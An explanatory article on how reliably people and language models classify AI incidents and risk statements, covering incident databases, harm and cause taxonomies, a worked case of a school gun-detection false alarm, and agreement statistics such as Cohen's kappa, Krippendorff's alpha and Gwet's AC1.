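# How reliably people classify AI incidents and risks

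## AI incidents, AI risks and the schemes that sort them

An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system plays a part in harm or near harm, such as a crash in which a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian. A risk statement is a passage describing harm that AI could cause, taken from a paper, company report, news article or post. Several organisations collect incidents, and at least one large project collects risk statements. People, and increasingly language models, sort the entries in both kinds of collection into categories such as the type of harm and its cause. Researchers and governments then count the entries in each category. These counts can be trusted only if two people who read the same entry with the same definitions would choose the same category, and that category is correct.

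### The main collections

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms from AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a news story or other report. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that maintains the archive, reviews submissions and groups reports of the same event under one incident number. Atherton (2026), one of the database's editors, reports that the latest incident number was 1618 at the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three months.

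The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. At the start of December 2026, the OECD listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event where harm could happen but has not. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository has a wider scope. AIAAIC describes it as an independent, public-interest record that covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

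The OECD total is about twelve times that of the AI Incident Database, but this doesn't mean it represents twelve times as much harm. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, attributed a similar gap between the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to different definitions and collection methods. The mix matters when sources are pooled. Of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

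The last two projects on the list are from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For the AI Risk Repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues extracted 1,725 risk statements from 74 existing lists or classifications of AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2026). The AI Incident Tracker takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language-model pipeline to categorize them from their reports (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *AI Incident Tracker*).

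### Who uses the counts

The simplest statistic from an incident database is a yearly total. The AI Index, Stanford University's annual statistical report on AI, takes its incident figures from the AI Incident Database, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts them for a general audience. The consultancy blog RockCyber gives the newest AI Index figure as 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Producing such a total requires one judgement about each report, which is whether it describes an incident that belongs in the database and is not already there.

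Most other uses also depend on the categories. The OECD built its monitor to give policymakers and regulators evidence about which risks are real and which kinds of system cause them. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety and cyberattacks, and tracked how each theme's share of coverage changed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) names the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine as users of the tracker's output.

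Slattery and colleagues go furthest in proposing uses. They suggest that a company could use their subdomains as a checklist before releasing a product, and that an auditor could structure an audit around their domains. They also suggest that regulators could aim training requirements at risks caused by human decisions (a little under 40 percent of those in the repository) and technical standards at risks caused by the actions of AI systems (42 percent). That last proposal depends on coders being able to tell the two kinds of risk apart reliably. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet formally studied whether independent users can do so, and they recommend such a study.

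### What the taxonomies cover

A taxonomy is a set of defined categories for sorting cases. Using one means answering a few questions about each case: what harm occurred, what caused it, whether anyone intended it, when in the system's life it arose, and how severe it was. No single scheme handles all of these questions equally well. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) draws its main distinction between schemes that classify why an incident happened and schemes that classify what harm it did.

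The MIT causal taxonomy belongs with the first group. It has three variables, and the coder picks exactly one value for each:

- **Entity:** whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that caused the risk.
- **Intent:** whether the outcome was an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment, the point at which a finished system goes into use.

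Each variable also has an "other" value for cases that fit neither option or lack the necessary detail.

Its companion, the MIT domain taxonomy, sorts hazards and harms into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These are divided into 24 subdomains. Domains can overlap, so one risk may belong to several. The AI Incident Database uses an earlier edition with 23 subdomains, which doesn't include the newest subdomain, covering risks from interactions between AI systems.

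Hoffmann and Frase wrote the harm taxonomy of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It lets coders record an AI harm only when four elements are present: an AI system, an entity that suffers, an actual or potential harm, and a direct link between that harm and what the AI did. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have happened without its behaviour. A 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall, does not qualify because staff had failed to set the brakes after a maintenance check.

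The CSET scheme then separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify (injury, financial loss, property damage), from intangible harm, such as a civil rights violation. For tangible harm, the coder also records how close the incident came to causing it. If a self-driving car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, it is a harm issue, meaning that the same fault could plausibly hurt someone later.

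The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is the most technical of the four. The coder records what the system was for (recognising faces, say), what technology it used and what technical failure caused the bad behaviour. Each answer is marked "known" or "potential". The "potential" label is needed because news stories seldom contain this information.

Severity has the least coverage. Hoffmann and Frase left it for future work in 2023, and the MIT tracker has since added a severity rating based on the CSET taxonomy. The OECD monitor also has a severity field, but in the case below its value is "AI incident", which indicates that harm happened but not how bad it was.

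The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET scheme, the MIT scheme, and the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. The database's founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has yet applied any of the schemes to the whole database.

### One incident, from news report to codes

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating Doritos outside the school with friends. Omnilert software, which searches footage from school security cameras for guns, raised an alert. Armed police made Allen kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found no gun. Tsui and Sottile reported the incident for CNN in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. A coder classifying an AI incident usually starts from an article like this.

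The event has at least three sets of codes. Software produced the sets in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* and the OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025), and people on Jiao's team produced the third.

| Record | Harm or hazard | Cause | Also recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (MIT taxonomy) | Lack of capability or robustness | AI | Unintentional; post-deployment |
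| OECD | Psychological; human or fundamental rights | Malfunction of the AI system | "AI incident" under severity |
| Jiao and colleagues | For the child, loss of rights and freedoms; for society, erosion of due process | General robustness and reliability failure | Contributing failure: no human confirmation step |

The coder first decides whether this is an incident. It is under any definition in use, because police actually handcuffed a boy who had done nothing.

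Classifications of the type of harm also differ. Jiao and colleagues identified the harm as loss of liberty and rejected physical harm because Allen suffered no bodily injury. The OECD monitor put psychological harm first. A coder using the CSET scheme, as its makers adapted it for the AI Incident Database, could record a civil rights violation but would have no category for distress, and might be unsure whether drawn guns count as a near miss for physical injury. Even a single system can give inconsistent explanations. The OECD's software generated a separate explanation for each of more than thirty articles about the event. It classified every one as an AI incident, but one explanation cites physical and psychological harm while another rules out physical injury.

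The cause is harder to classify. A coder who had only the first news stories would probably name the AI, as the AI Incident Database's software did. Eight days after the event, though, Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) set out a timeline. Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23. According to the local news site The Banner, the state's inspector general for education later found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make a user miss the cancellation message.

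The coder could choose "AI" because of the false alert or "human" because of the principal's call. The coder could also choose "other", but the case for it depends on the edition of the definitions. In the 2026 text by Slattery and colleagues, "other" explicitly covers risks that arise from the interaction of humans and AI. The older wording in the AI Incident Database limits it to causes that are ambiguous or neither human nor AI. The CSET test of a direct link is easier to apply, because without the alert the principal would have had nothing to report.

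Timing is easy to code, since every school in the district had had the system since spring 2024. Intent is harder because it depends on which outcome the coder considers. "Unintentional" fits the handcuffing better than the alert, because nobody planned to handcuff a student, but alerts that came to nothing were routine. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded to the district required police notification.

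The database's software assigned the incident to subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, the most common subdomain in the database. A coder who gives more weight to the principal's call might prefer "overreliance and unsafe use". Allen's grandfather believes that racial bias played a part. The inspector general found no bias in the system, but a coder who sided with the family would also have to consider the discrimination domain.

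Early stories focused on one handcuffed student. In November 2026, four students sued, all alleging that police had detained them at gunpoint. The incident would now get a different rating on any severity scale that depends on the number of people harmed.

### Agreement and correctness

The person or model that makes these choices is called the coder, though some researchers say annotator or rater. The codebook contains the written definitions, rules and examples that the coder uses to choose a category. In double coding, two coders classify the same case independently. Jiao and colleagues used this method after a pilot round. Two members of the team coded each remaining incident separately and then discussed the cases on which they differed. The category that coders agree on after such a discussion is the consensus label. The team measured agreement on a sample of 150 incidents before the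 discussions, which is the right order because coders agree on consensus labels by definition.

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders agree when they use the same codebook. Validity is how well the assigned category captures what it is meant to capture. The Kenwood case shows why high reliability does not guarantee validity.

Jiao and colleagues noted "no human confirmation step before an armed response" as a contributing failure, but three people had checked the alert and cancelled it. The phrase is true if it means that nobody confirmed a gun before the police came. But the district already had a review step, so the remedy is a way to stop a cancelled alert from being passed on, which the district lacked.

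Now suppose two coders read only the opening sentence of *The Guardian*'s story, as the AI Incident Database reproduces it, in which the AI system itself calls the local police. Both must record whether a human reviewed the alert before the police heard of it. Both answer no, so they agree perfectly on a false answer. Adding more coders with the same sentence would not expose the error, because they would all get it from the same source.

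"AI" could also be the wrong entity code, depending on what the code is meant to record. The AI Incident Database defines the variable as the entity that a source *presents* as the main cause. By that definition, the two coders described the article correctly, but it would be a mistake to read the total as a count of what actually caused the incidents.

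## How agreement between coders is measured

When two people code each incident, an agreement statistic reduces their pairs of codes to a single number. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require independent coders and a random sample of the cases whose coding is being checked for reliability.

Even with properly collected codes, the choice of statistic can decide the verdict. Suppose two coders judge 100 incidents for a rare harm and answer yes or no for each:

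| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Coder A: no** | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 92 incidents. For this table, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are both about 0.29, and Gwet's AC1 is about 0.91. Nearly all researchers would accept the AC1 value, but few would accept the other two. All three coefficients are calculated from the same four counts and differ only in how much of the agreement they attribute to chance.

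### The formulas

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which the coders match:

$$p_a = \frac{2 + 90}{100} = 0.92$$

Percent agreement makes no allowance for chance, which matters a great deal when a category is rare. Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that coders who both seldom say yes must agree on most cases. If two people each say yes to six of 100 incidents, they can disagree on at most 12, so their agreement cannot fall below 88 percent, and 92 percent is close to that minimum.

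Scott's pi, Cohen's kappa and AC1 correct for this with the same expression, in which $p_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance:

$$\frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The top is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the bottom is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance.

For **Cohen's kappa**, imagine that each coder keeps to their own rate of yes answers but hands them out without looking at the incidents. If $p_{Ak}$ and $p_{Bk}$ are the shares of cases that coders A and B put in category $k$, then

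$$p_e = \sum_k p_{Ak}\,p_{Bk} = 0.06 \times 0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.94 = 0.8872$$

Blind coders would therefore agree on about 88.7 incidents. The real coders agreed on 92, which is 3.3 more out of a possible 11.3, so kappa is 3.3 divided by 11.3, or 0.29.

**Scott's pi**, published five years before kappa, pools the two coders' answers before calculating chance agreement. If $\pi_k$ is the average share of cases the two coders put in category $k$, then $p_e = \sum_k \pi_k^2$. Pi differs from kappa when one coder says yes more often than the other. In this example both coders say yes to 6 percent of cases, so pi equals kappa.

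**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if chance had produced the codes. For two coders and a yes-or-no question there is a shortcut. Put all 200 codes in one pool. It holds 12 yeses and 188 noes, and 8 incidents have one of each, so

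$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{(200 - 1) \times 8}{12 \times 188} = 0.294$$

Chance here means drawing pairs of codes at random from the pool. In large samples, alpha and pi have the same value for data of this kind, but alpha has the practical advantage of working with any number of coders and with missing codes. When $m$ people have coded a case, alpha weights each pair of their codes by $1/(m-1)$ so that every code counts once. It excludes cases with only one code.

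**AC1** is the work of the statistician Kilem Gwet, who began from a different picture of coders. Suppose they are certain about most cases and toss a fair coin for the rest. An agreement is then due to chance only if at least one of them tossed a coin, and half of such cases end in agreement. Nobody can observe how many cases involved a coin, so Gwet estimated the share from how evenly the coders use the two categories, as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. That is 1 when yes and no are equally common, and it shrinks towards zero as either one disappears. Half of it gives

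$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94 = 0.1128$$

By this estimate, about 23 of the 100 incidents involved a coin toss, and about 11 of those were lucky agreements. With $Q$ categories, the formula becomes $p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$.

In a table from a chapter by Gwet, yes and no are about equally common. Both coders say yes to 35 cases, both say no to 40, and they disagree on the other 25. Comparing this table with the rare-harm example shows where the choice of measure matters.

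| Measure | Chance agreement, rare harm | Value, rare harm | Value, Gwet's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Scott's pi | 0.887 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.887 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.887 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.113 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The four corrected measures are within about 0.01 of each other when the categories are balanced. When one category is rare, AC1 goes up and the other three go down.

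### The dispute over rare categories

The problem is usually called a paradox, after a 1990 paper on high agreement with low kappa in which Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two paradoxes. The table shows one of them: coders agree on nearly everything, but kappa is low because one category dominates. If the same 92 agreements had been split evenly between yes and no, kappa would have been 0.84.

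The other paradox is that kappa can rise when coders differ more in how often they use a category. If all eight disagreements go the same way, with coder A saying yes to ten incidents and coder B to only two, agreement is still 92 percent, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.31. Pi and alpha don't change, because they are based on the two coders' pooled answers, which still include 12 yeses. One of Hayes and Krippendorff's main objections to kappa is that coders get a lower score for using the categories at similar rates.

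In *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, Gwet objects to the idea of chance agreement itself. Gwet argues that multiplying the coders' rates gives a probability of agreement only if their answers are independent. Competent coders' answers are not independent, so the product has no clear meaning. It is hard to believe that two people who read 100 incident reports would have agreed on 89 of them by luck.

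Vach and Gerke defended kappa in a reply. They pointed out that Gwet's chance term, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is also the probability that two independent coders with the same rate *disagree*, which is why the two chance figures in the table, 0.887 and 0.113, add up to 1. With this term, even two coders who each assigned six yes codes at random across the 100 incidents would get an average AC1 of 0.87. Two who never agreed on a yes would get 0.86. At these rates of yes, AC1 can therefore range only from 0.86 to 1, and 0.91 is in the lower half of that range.

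Communication researchers had been having a similar argument. Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, listed 13 paradoxes and nine abnormalities in the standard measures, including alpha. Krippendorff replied that most of these came from how the three had described the measures. He argued that codes that are nearly all the same carry little information about whether the coders can tell cases apart, and that researchers should report how much information there is alongside alpha. The two sides also disagreed about what "reliability" means. In *Do Not Force Agreement* (2016), Krippendorff's opponents held that it means agreement between coders, and accused him of redefining a term he had once used in the same way.

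The most ambitious attempt to settle the matter with data is *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022). More than 300 people judged online which of several bars was the longest. The researchers had drawn the bars, so they knew every right answer. They set the lengths so that people who guessed would almost always be choosing between the two longest bars. Two people guessing should then agree on the right bar about as often as on the wrong one, so the researchers took twice the rate of agreement on wrong bars as the true rate of chance agreement. They subtracted this from percent agreement to get a true reliability for each of 384 reconstructed sessions of 100 paired judgements.

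Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, with an $r^2$ of 0.84. AC1 came next at 0.72, and pi, kappa and alpha tied for last at 0.31. True reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.60 and kappa averaged 0.24. When the split between categories went from 50/50 to 99/1, true reliability barely changed, but kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04.

This is good evidence that kappa's chance term greatly overstates how often people guess, but weaker evidence about rare harms. The true value in the experiment is a share of all judgements, so at a 99 to 1 split it depends almost entirely on the common category. A session of 100 pairs would contain about one case of the rare kind, which is too little to judge whether the raters could recognise it. Bars also have a correct length, and people misjudge them more or less at random, whereas incident coders often disagree because they read a definition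 differently, and they may do so in the same way every time.

Kappa can be much lower when a harm is rare, even if the coders are just as accurate. Suppose two coders each catch 90 percent of the true cases of a harm, wrongly say yes to 5 percent of the other incidents, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the incidents involve the harm, the coders agree on 86 percent of incidents and their kappa is 0.72. If only 5 percent do, agreement rises to 90 percent but kappa falls to 0.41. Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, plotted the same relation and found that the drop becomes visible once one category holds more than about 60 percent of cases.

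The coders in this example are equally skilled in both settings, so the drop in kappa comes from the rarity of the harm. Comparing the kappa of a common harm with that of a rare one is therefore partly a comparison of how common the harms are. But yes codes are also less dependable when the harm is rare. In the balanced set, 95 percent of a coder's yeses are correct. In the rare set only 49 percent are, because the large harmless majority produces about as many false alarms as there are true cases.

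Which measure to use depends on what the codes are for. Percent agreement is enough for a researcher who wants to know how often two coders would give a randomly chosen incident the same code, and AC1 adds little to it. A researcher who wants to count or study the rare harm needs to know whether different coders pick out the same incidents. In the table, at least one coder said yes to ten incidents, but both said yes to only two of them. For this purpose 0.29 is the better summary, and printing the four counts is better still, because readers can then compute whichever measure they prefer.

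### Labels and thresholds

There are two widely used conventions for interpreting an agreement coefficient such as 0.29 or 0.67. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed verbal labels in 1977, and Krippendorff set minimum values for drawing conclusions from coded data.

| Value | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Firm conclusions |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions from 0.67 up |
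| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Too low |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Too low |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Too low |

Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions between their labels were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. They meant the labels for kappa, and Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply them to AC1, which nearly always comes out higher. In the running example, the same two coders would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The labels also differed in a real study by Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, in which pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair had a kappa of 0.565, or "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, or "substantial".

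*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) traces Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold to a remark in his 1980 textbook that correlations between two coded variables tend not to reach statistical significance when reliability is below 0.8. The threshold therefore began as an observation about one kind of analysis. It also came with the condition that disagreements be random, which later users often dropped.

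Reidsma and Carletta tested how much the condition matters. They generated 3,000 artificial cases with known labels, corrupted the labels to simulate human coders, trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases and tested it on the rest. When the simulated coders made random mistakes, the network learned to ignore them even when kappa was very low. When the coders overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it appeared more accurate than it was because the test labels contained the same mistake. Where the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. Passing a threshold therefore does not protect against a shared or one-sided bias. They suggest checking whether one coder's choices predict the other's in the cases where the two disagree.

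AI incident researchers use both conventions. The MIT AI Risk Initiative interprets its agreement scores with the Landis and Koch labels, while Jiao and colleagues apply Krippendorff's thresholds. The choice can change how a score is interpreted. Jiao's team got an alpha of 0.67 for the type of failure behind an incident. Under the Landis and Koch labels, that would be "substantial" agreement, but the team treated every finding that depends on it as provisional.

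Neither scale accounts for how much error a particular conclusion can tolerate. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018) tried to account for this in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*. Three experts produced 300 reference measurements of time from video. The researchers then simulated 4,900 evaluators with different mixtures of systematic and random error to work out what a given level of agreement implies about the size of the errors. The maintainers of an incident database could do something similar by working out how low agreement could fall before the database's main finding changed.

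### Ordered categories

The measures described so far count all disagreements equally. This is too crude for a severity scale, because an injury rating of "serious" is closer to "moderate" than to "none".

Quadratic weighted kappa deals with this by squaring the distance between the two ratings:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that coder A puts at level $i$ and coder B at level $j$. As in Cohen's kappa, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected if each coder used each level as often as they actually did but assigned levels to cases at random. Disagreements of one level have a weight of 1, two levels a weight of 4, and three levels a weight of 9. With only two levels, the formula reduces to ordinary Cohen's kappa, so the rare-harm table still gives 0.29.

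This leniency can hide consistent disagreement. Suppose coder A spreads cases evenly over the bottom three levels of a four-level severity scale, and coder B always rates one level higher. They never give the same rating, yet their quadratic weighted kappa is 0.57, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. For its ordered scales, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports the share of exact matches alongside the weighted figure, which would reveal a case like this.

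Squared distances also assume that all steps on a scale are the same size, but the step from minor to moderate harm may not equal the step from serious injury to death. Krippendorff's version of alpha for ranks avoids this assumption by making the distance between two ranks larger when more of the coders' ratings fall between them. In the worked example, four coders rate 12 items on a five-point scale and leave some blank. Alpha is 0.74 if the points are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers.

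The gap between alpha for ordered and unordered categories can be much larger. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on whether the tone made an election challenger look like a sure loser, somewhat competitive, competitive or a likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when the categories were treated as ordered and 0.48 when they were treated as unordered, because most disagreements were between adjacent categories. Two studies of severity can therefore report alphas that differ by nearly 0.3 only because one took the order of the categories into account.

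### Cases with several labels, and one category at a time

Many incidents fit more than one category, and a scheme may let coders record all that apply. Exact matching is too strict for such a scheme because it counts partial agreement as disagreement. If one coder files the Kenwood High School case under "lack of capability or robustness" and another files it under both that category and "overreliance and unsafe use", they agree on one of the second coder's two categories.

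Alpha can accommodate this with a distance between sets. For the sets of labels $C$ and $K$ that two coders give to a case, Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to a text-coding program, uses

$$d(C,K) = |C| + |K| - 2\,|C \cap K|$$

which is the number of labels that one coder used and the other did not. The observed disagreement is the sum of these distances divided by the total number of labels. In the Kenwood example the coders used three labels between them and one has no partner, so the disagreement is one third. Two coders with no label in common would score 1. The expected disagreement applies the same ratio to sets paired by chance, and alpha follows as before.

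A 2025 extension of kappa to several raters, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, also allows several labels per case, as well as categories nested in broader ones, like the MIT subdomains within their domains. It works out observed agreement $P_{o,c}$ and chance agreement $P_{e,c}$ for each category $c$ and then adds them up:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_c (P_{o,c} - P_{e,c})}{\sum_c (1 - P_{e,c})}$$

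The paper advises researchers to look at the kappa for each category as well, because the low-kappa problem can affect one term of the sum without being noticeable in the total.

That advice holds for any scheme with more than two categories. A single figure for all seven MIT domains would reflect mostly the common ones, and it could stay high even if coders were unable to recognise a rare one. Turning each category into a yes-or-no question and computing agreement on it separately avoids this problem. Even the simple percentage is informative when calculated this way. In the running table, the two coders gave 12 yes codes in total, and 4 of those (33 percent) matched the other coder's answer. Of the 188 no codes, 180 (96 percent) matched. The overall figure of 92 percent is an average of these two percentages, weighted heavily towards the no codes.

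### Intervals and sample size

The kappa of 0.29 ("fair" agreement) is also weak because it depends on a handful of incidents. If the coders had both said yes to one of the eight incidents they split on, kappa would have been 0.42 ("moderate"). If one coder had said no to one of the two they agreed on, it would have been 0.13 ("slight").

A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. For two coders who say yes at the same rate $\pi$, the standard error of kappa in a large sample of $n$ cases is the square root of

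$$\frac{1-\kappa}{n}\left[(1-\kappa)(1-2\kappa) + \frac{\kappa(2-\kappa)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\right]$$

For the table it is 0.18, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.07 to 0.65, so the coders' agreement could be no better than chance or close to Krippendorff's lower threshold. The same kind of calculation gives an interval of about 0.85 to 0.97 for AC1. This interval is much narrower because of the 90 incidents that no coder thought harmful, and it adds no information about the other ten.

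There is no simple formula for alpha's confidence interval, so Hayes and Krippendorff use bootstrapping. A program draws pairs of codes at random from the real data, with repeats allowed, until it has as many pairs as the original, then recomputes alpha. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. For the election articles, which had an alpha of 0.76, the interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81.

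The same 10,000 results can be used to estimate something more useful, the probability that the true alpha is below the minimum a researcher has set. For the articles, this probability was about 1 percent with a minimum of 0.70 and 95 percent with a minimum of 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff consider the more familiar test, whether agreement is better than chance, irrelevant. Agreement can be well above chance when the data are still too unreliable to use.

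Rare categories need so many cases because the final term of the standard error grows as $\pi$, and therefore $2\pi(1-\pi)$, gets small. The middle column below uses the formula to give the number of double-coded cases needed to estimate kappa to within 0.10 either way when its true value is 0.80. The right-hand column uses a rule of thumb from ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, that a category needs enough codings to produce five agreements by chance alone. Two coders who each say yes at rate $\pi$ agree on a yes by chance in $\pi^2$ of cases, so the rule requires $5/\pi^2$ cases.

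| Share of cases in the category | Cases for kappa of 0.80 ± 0.10 | Cases for five chance agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 138 | 20 |
| 20% | 221 | 125 |
| 6% | 645 | 1,389 |
| 1% | 3,716 | 50,000 |

The rule of thumb requires too few double-coded incidents for common categories and impractically many for very rare ones, so the middle column is the better guide. Lower agreement increases the number needed. To narrow the interval around the running example's 0.29 to the same ±0.10, the coders would need to double-code about 1,280 incidents.

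Published sample-size tables can mislead readers who overlook their assumptions. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, used one such table to determine that 59 scans would be enough to test kappa against a value of 0.50 with 90 percent power. But a coder checking 59 incidents for a harm with a 6 percent rate would say yes only three or four times.

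Incident studies can easily have too few cases of a rare category to measure agreement on it. Jiao and colleagues measured reliability on 150 incidents, a reasonable number for their common categories. But only nine of their 1,331 incidents fell under financial, property and material harm, so a random sample of 150 would contain about one. One case is too few to show whether coders recognise that kind of harm, whichever statistic is used.

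When a harm is rare, double-coding enough random cases to measure agreement on it takes a lot of work. Researchers can reduce that work by drawing extra cases from those that a first coder or a keyword search has flagged as likely to involve the harm. The harm is then far more common in the sample than in the database, and this alone will usually make kappa higher. Researchers who sample this way have to weight the cases back to their true proportions before they report a figure for the whole collection. They also need to include some unflagged cases, or they will never see cases of the harm that the first pass missed.

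## How far coders agree on incident reports

Published agreement scores for AI incidents range from a weighted kappa of 0.31 to a perfect 1.00. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in what the coders had to decide, what they had to read and how well they already knew the categories.

### The MIT pilot

The 0.31 comes from a pilot that the MIT AI Risk Initiative ran to check its incident tracker and published in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports of ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Each filled in a classification survey alone, following the same instructions as the tracker's language model. They were not allowed to look anything up or use what they already knew about a case. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels, which the Initiative used to score several language models.

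The ten incidents included one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common. Rare domains therefore made up a much larger share of the sample than of the database.

Two of the five taxonomies in the survey are ordered scales. One rates the severity of ten types of harm separately, so ten incidents produced 100 pairs of ratings, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. The other gives each incident a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, from minimal to unacceptable, and had a kappa of 0.56. The Initiative suggests that differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and categories that call for judgement all contributed to the disagreement. With only one pair of reviewers, it could not tell how much each factor contributed.

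The severity score may understate how well the reviewers agreed. Few incidents involve more than two or three of the ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings were probably at the bottom of the scale, which tends to lower kappa. The 100 ratings also provide less evidence than 100 separate cases would, because all ten ratings of an incident depend on the same reports, and a reviewer who misunderstands one story can get several of them wrong.

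The AI Act score is based on only ten ratings. If the scale had two levels, used equally often, a kappa of 0.56 from ten cases would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to the maximum of 1. The real scale has more levels, so this interval is only a rough guide, but the pilot is clearly too small to show that reviewers find risk levels easier to agree on than severity.

The categories in the other three taxonomies (cause, domain and subdomain) have no natural order, and for these the Initiative relies on the share of exact matches. That share is not corrected for chance, but for domains the correction would be small. If the reviewers used each of the seven domains about as often as the sample design implies, they would match by chance on about 16 percent of incidents.

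Chance agreement matters more for cause, where the Initiative pools 30 codes covering entity, intent and timing for each of the ten incidents. Almost every incident in the AI Incident Database counts as post-deployment, so reviewers are likely to match on timing by chance. If two reviewers matched on all ten timing codes, six intent codes and five entity codes, their pooled score would be 70 percent, even though they could have matched on as many entity codes by tossing a coin between "human" and "AI".

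Ten cases also leave a wide margin of error. If two reviewers match on seven of ten domain codes, the 95 percent interval for their true rate of agreement runs from about 35 to 93 percent. Corrected for chance, that range corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 to 0.9, or "fair" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take about 80 incidents. The Initiative treats differences of one or two incidents as noise and plans a larger study.

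### Harm and failure codes for incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues provide better evidence about coding from news reports, because they measured agreement on 150 randomly chosen incidents. For each incident, a coder chose one category of harm to the child, one of harm to society and one primary failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved in the harm). Alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes.

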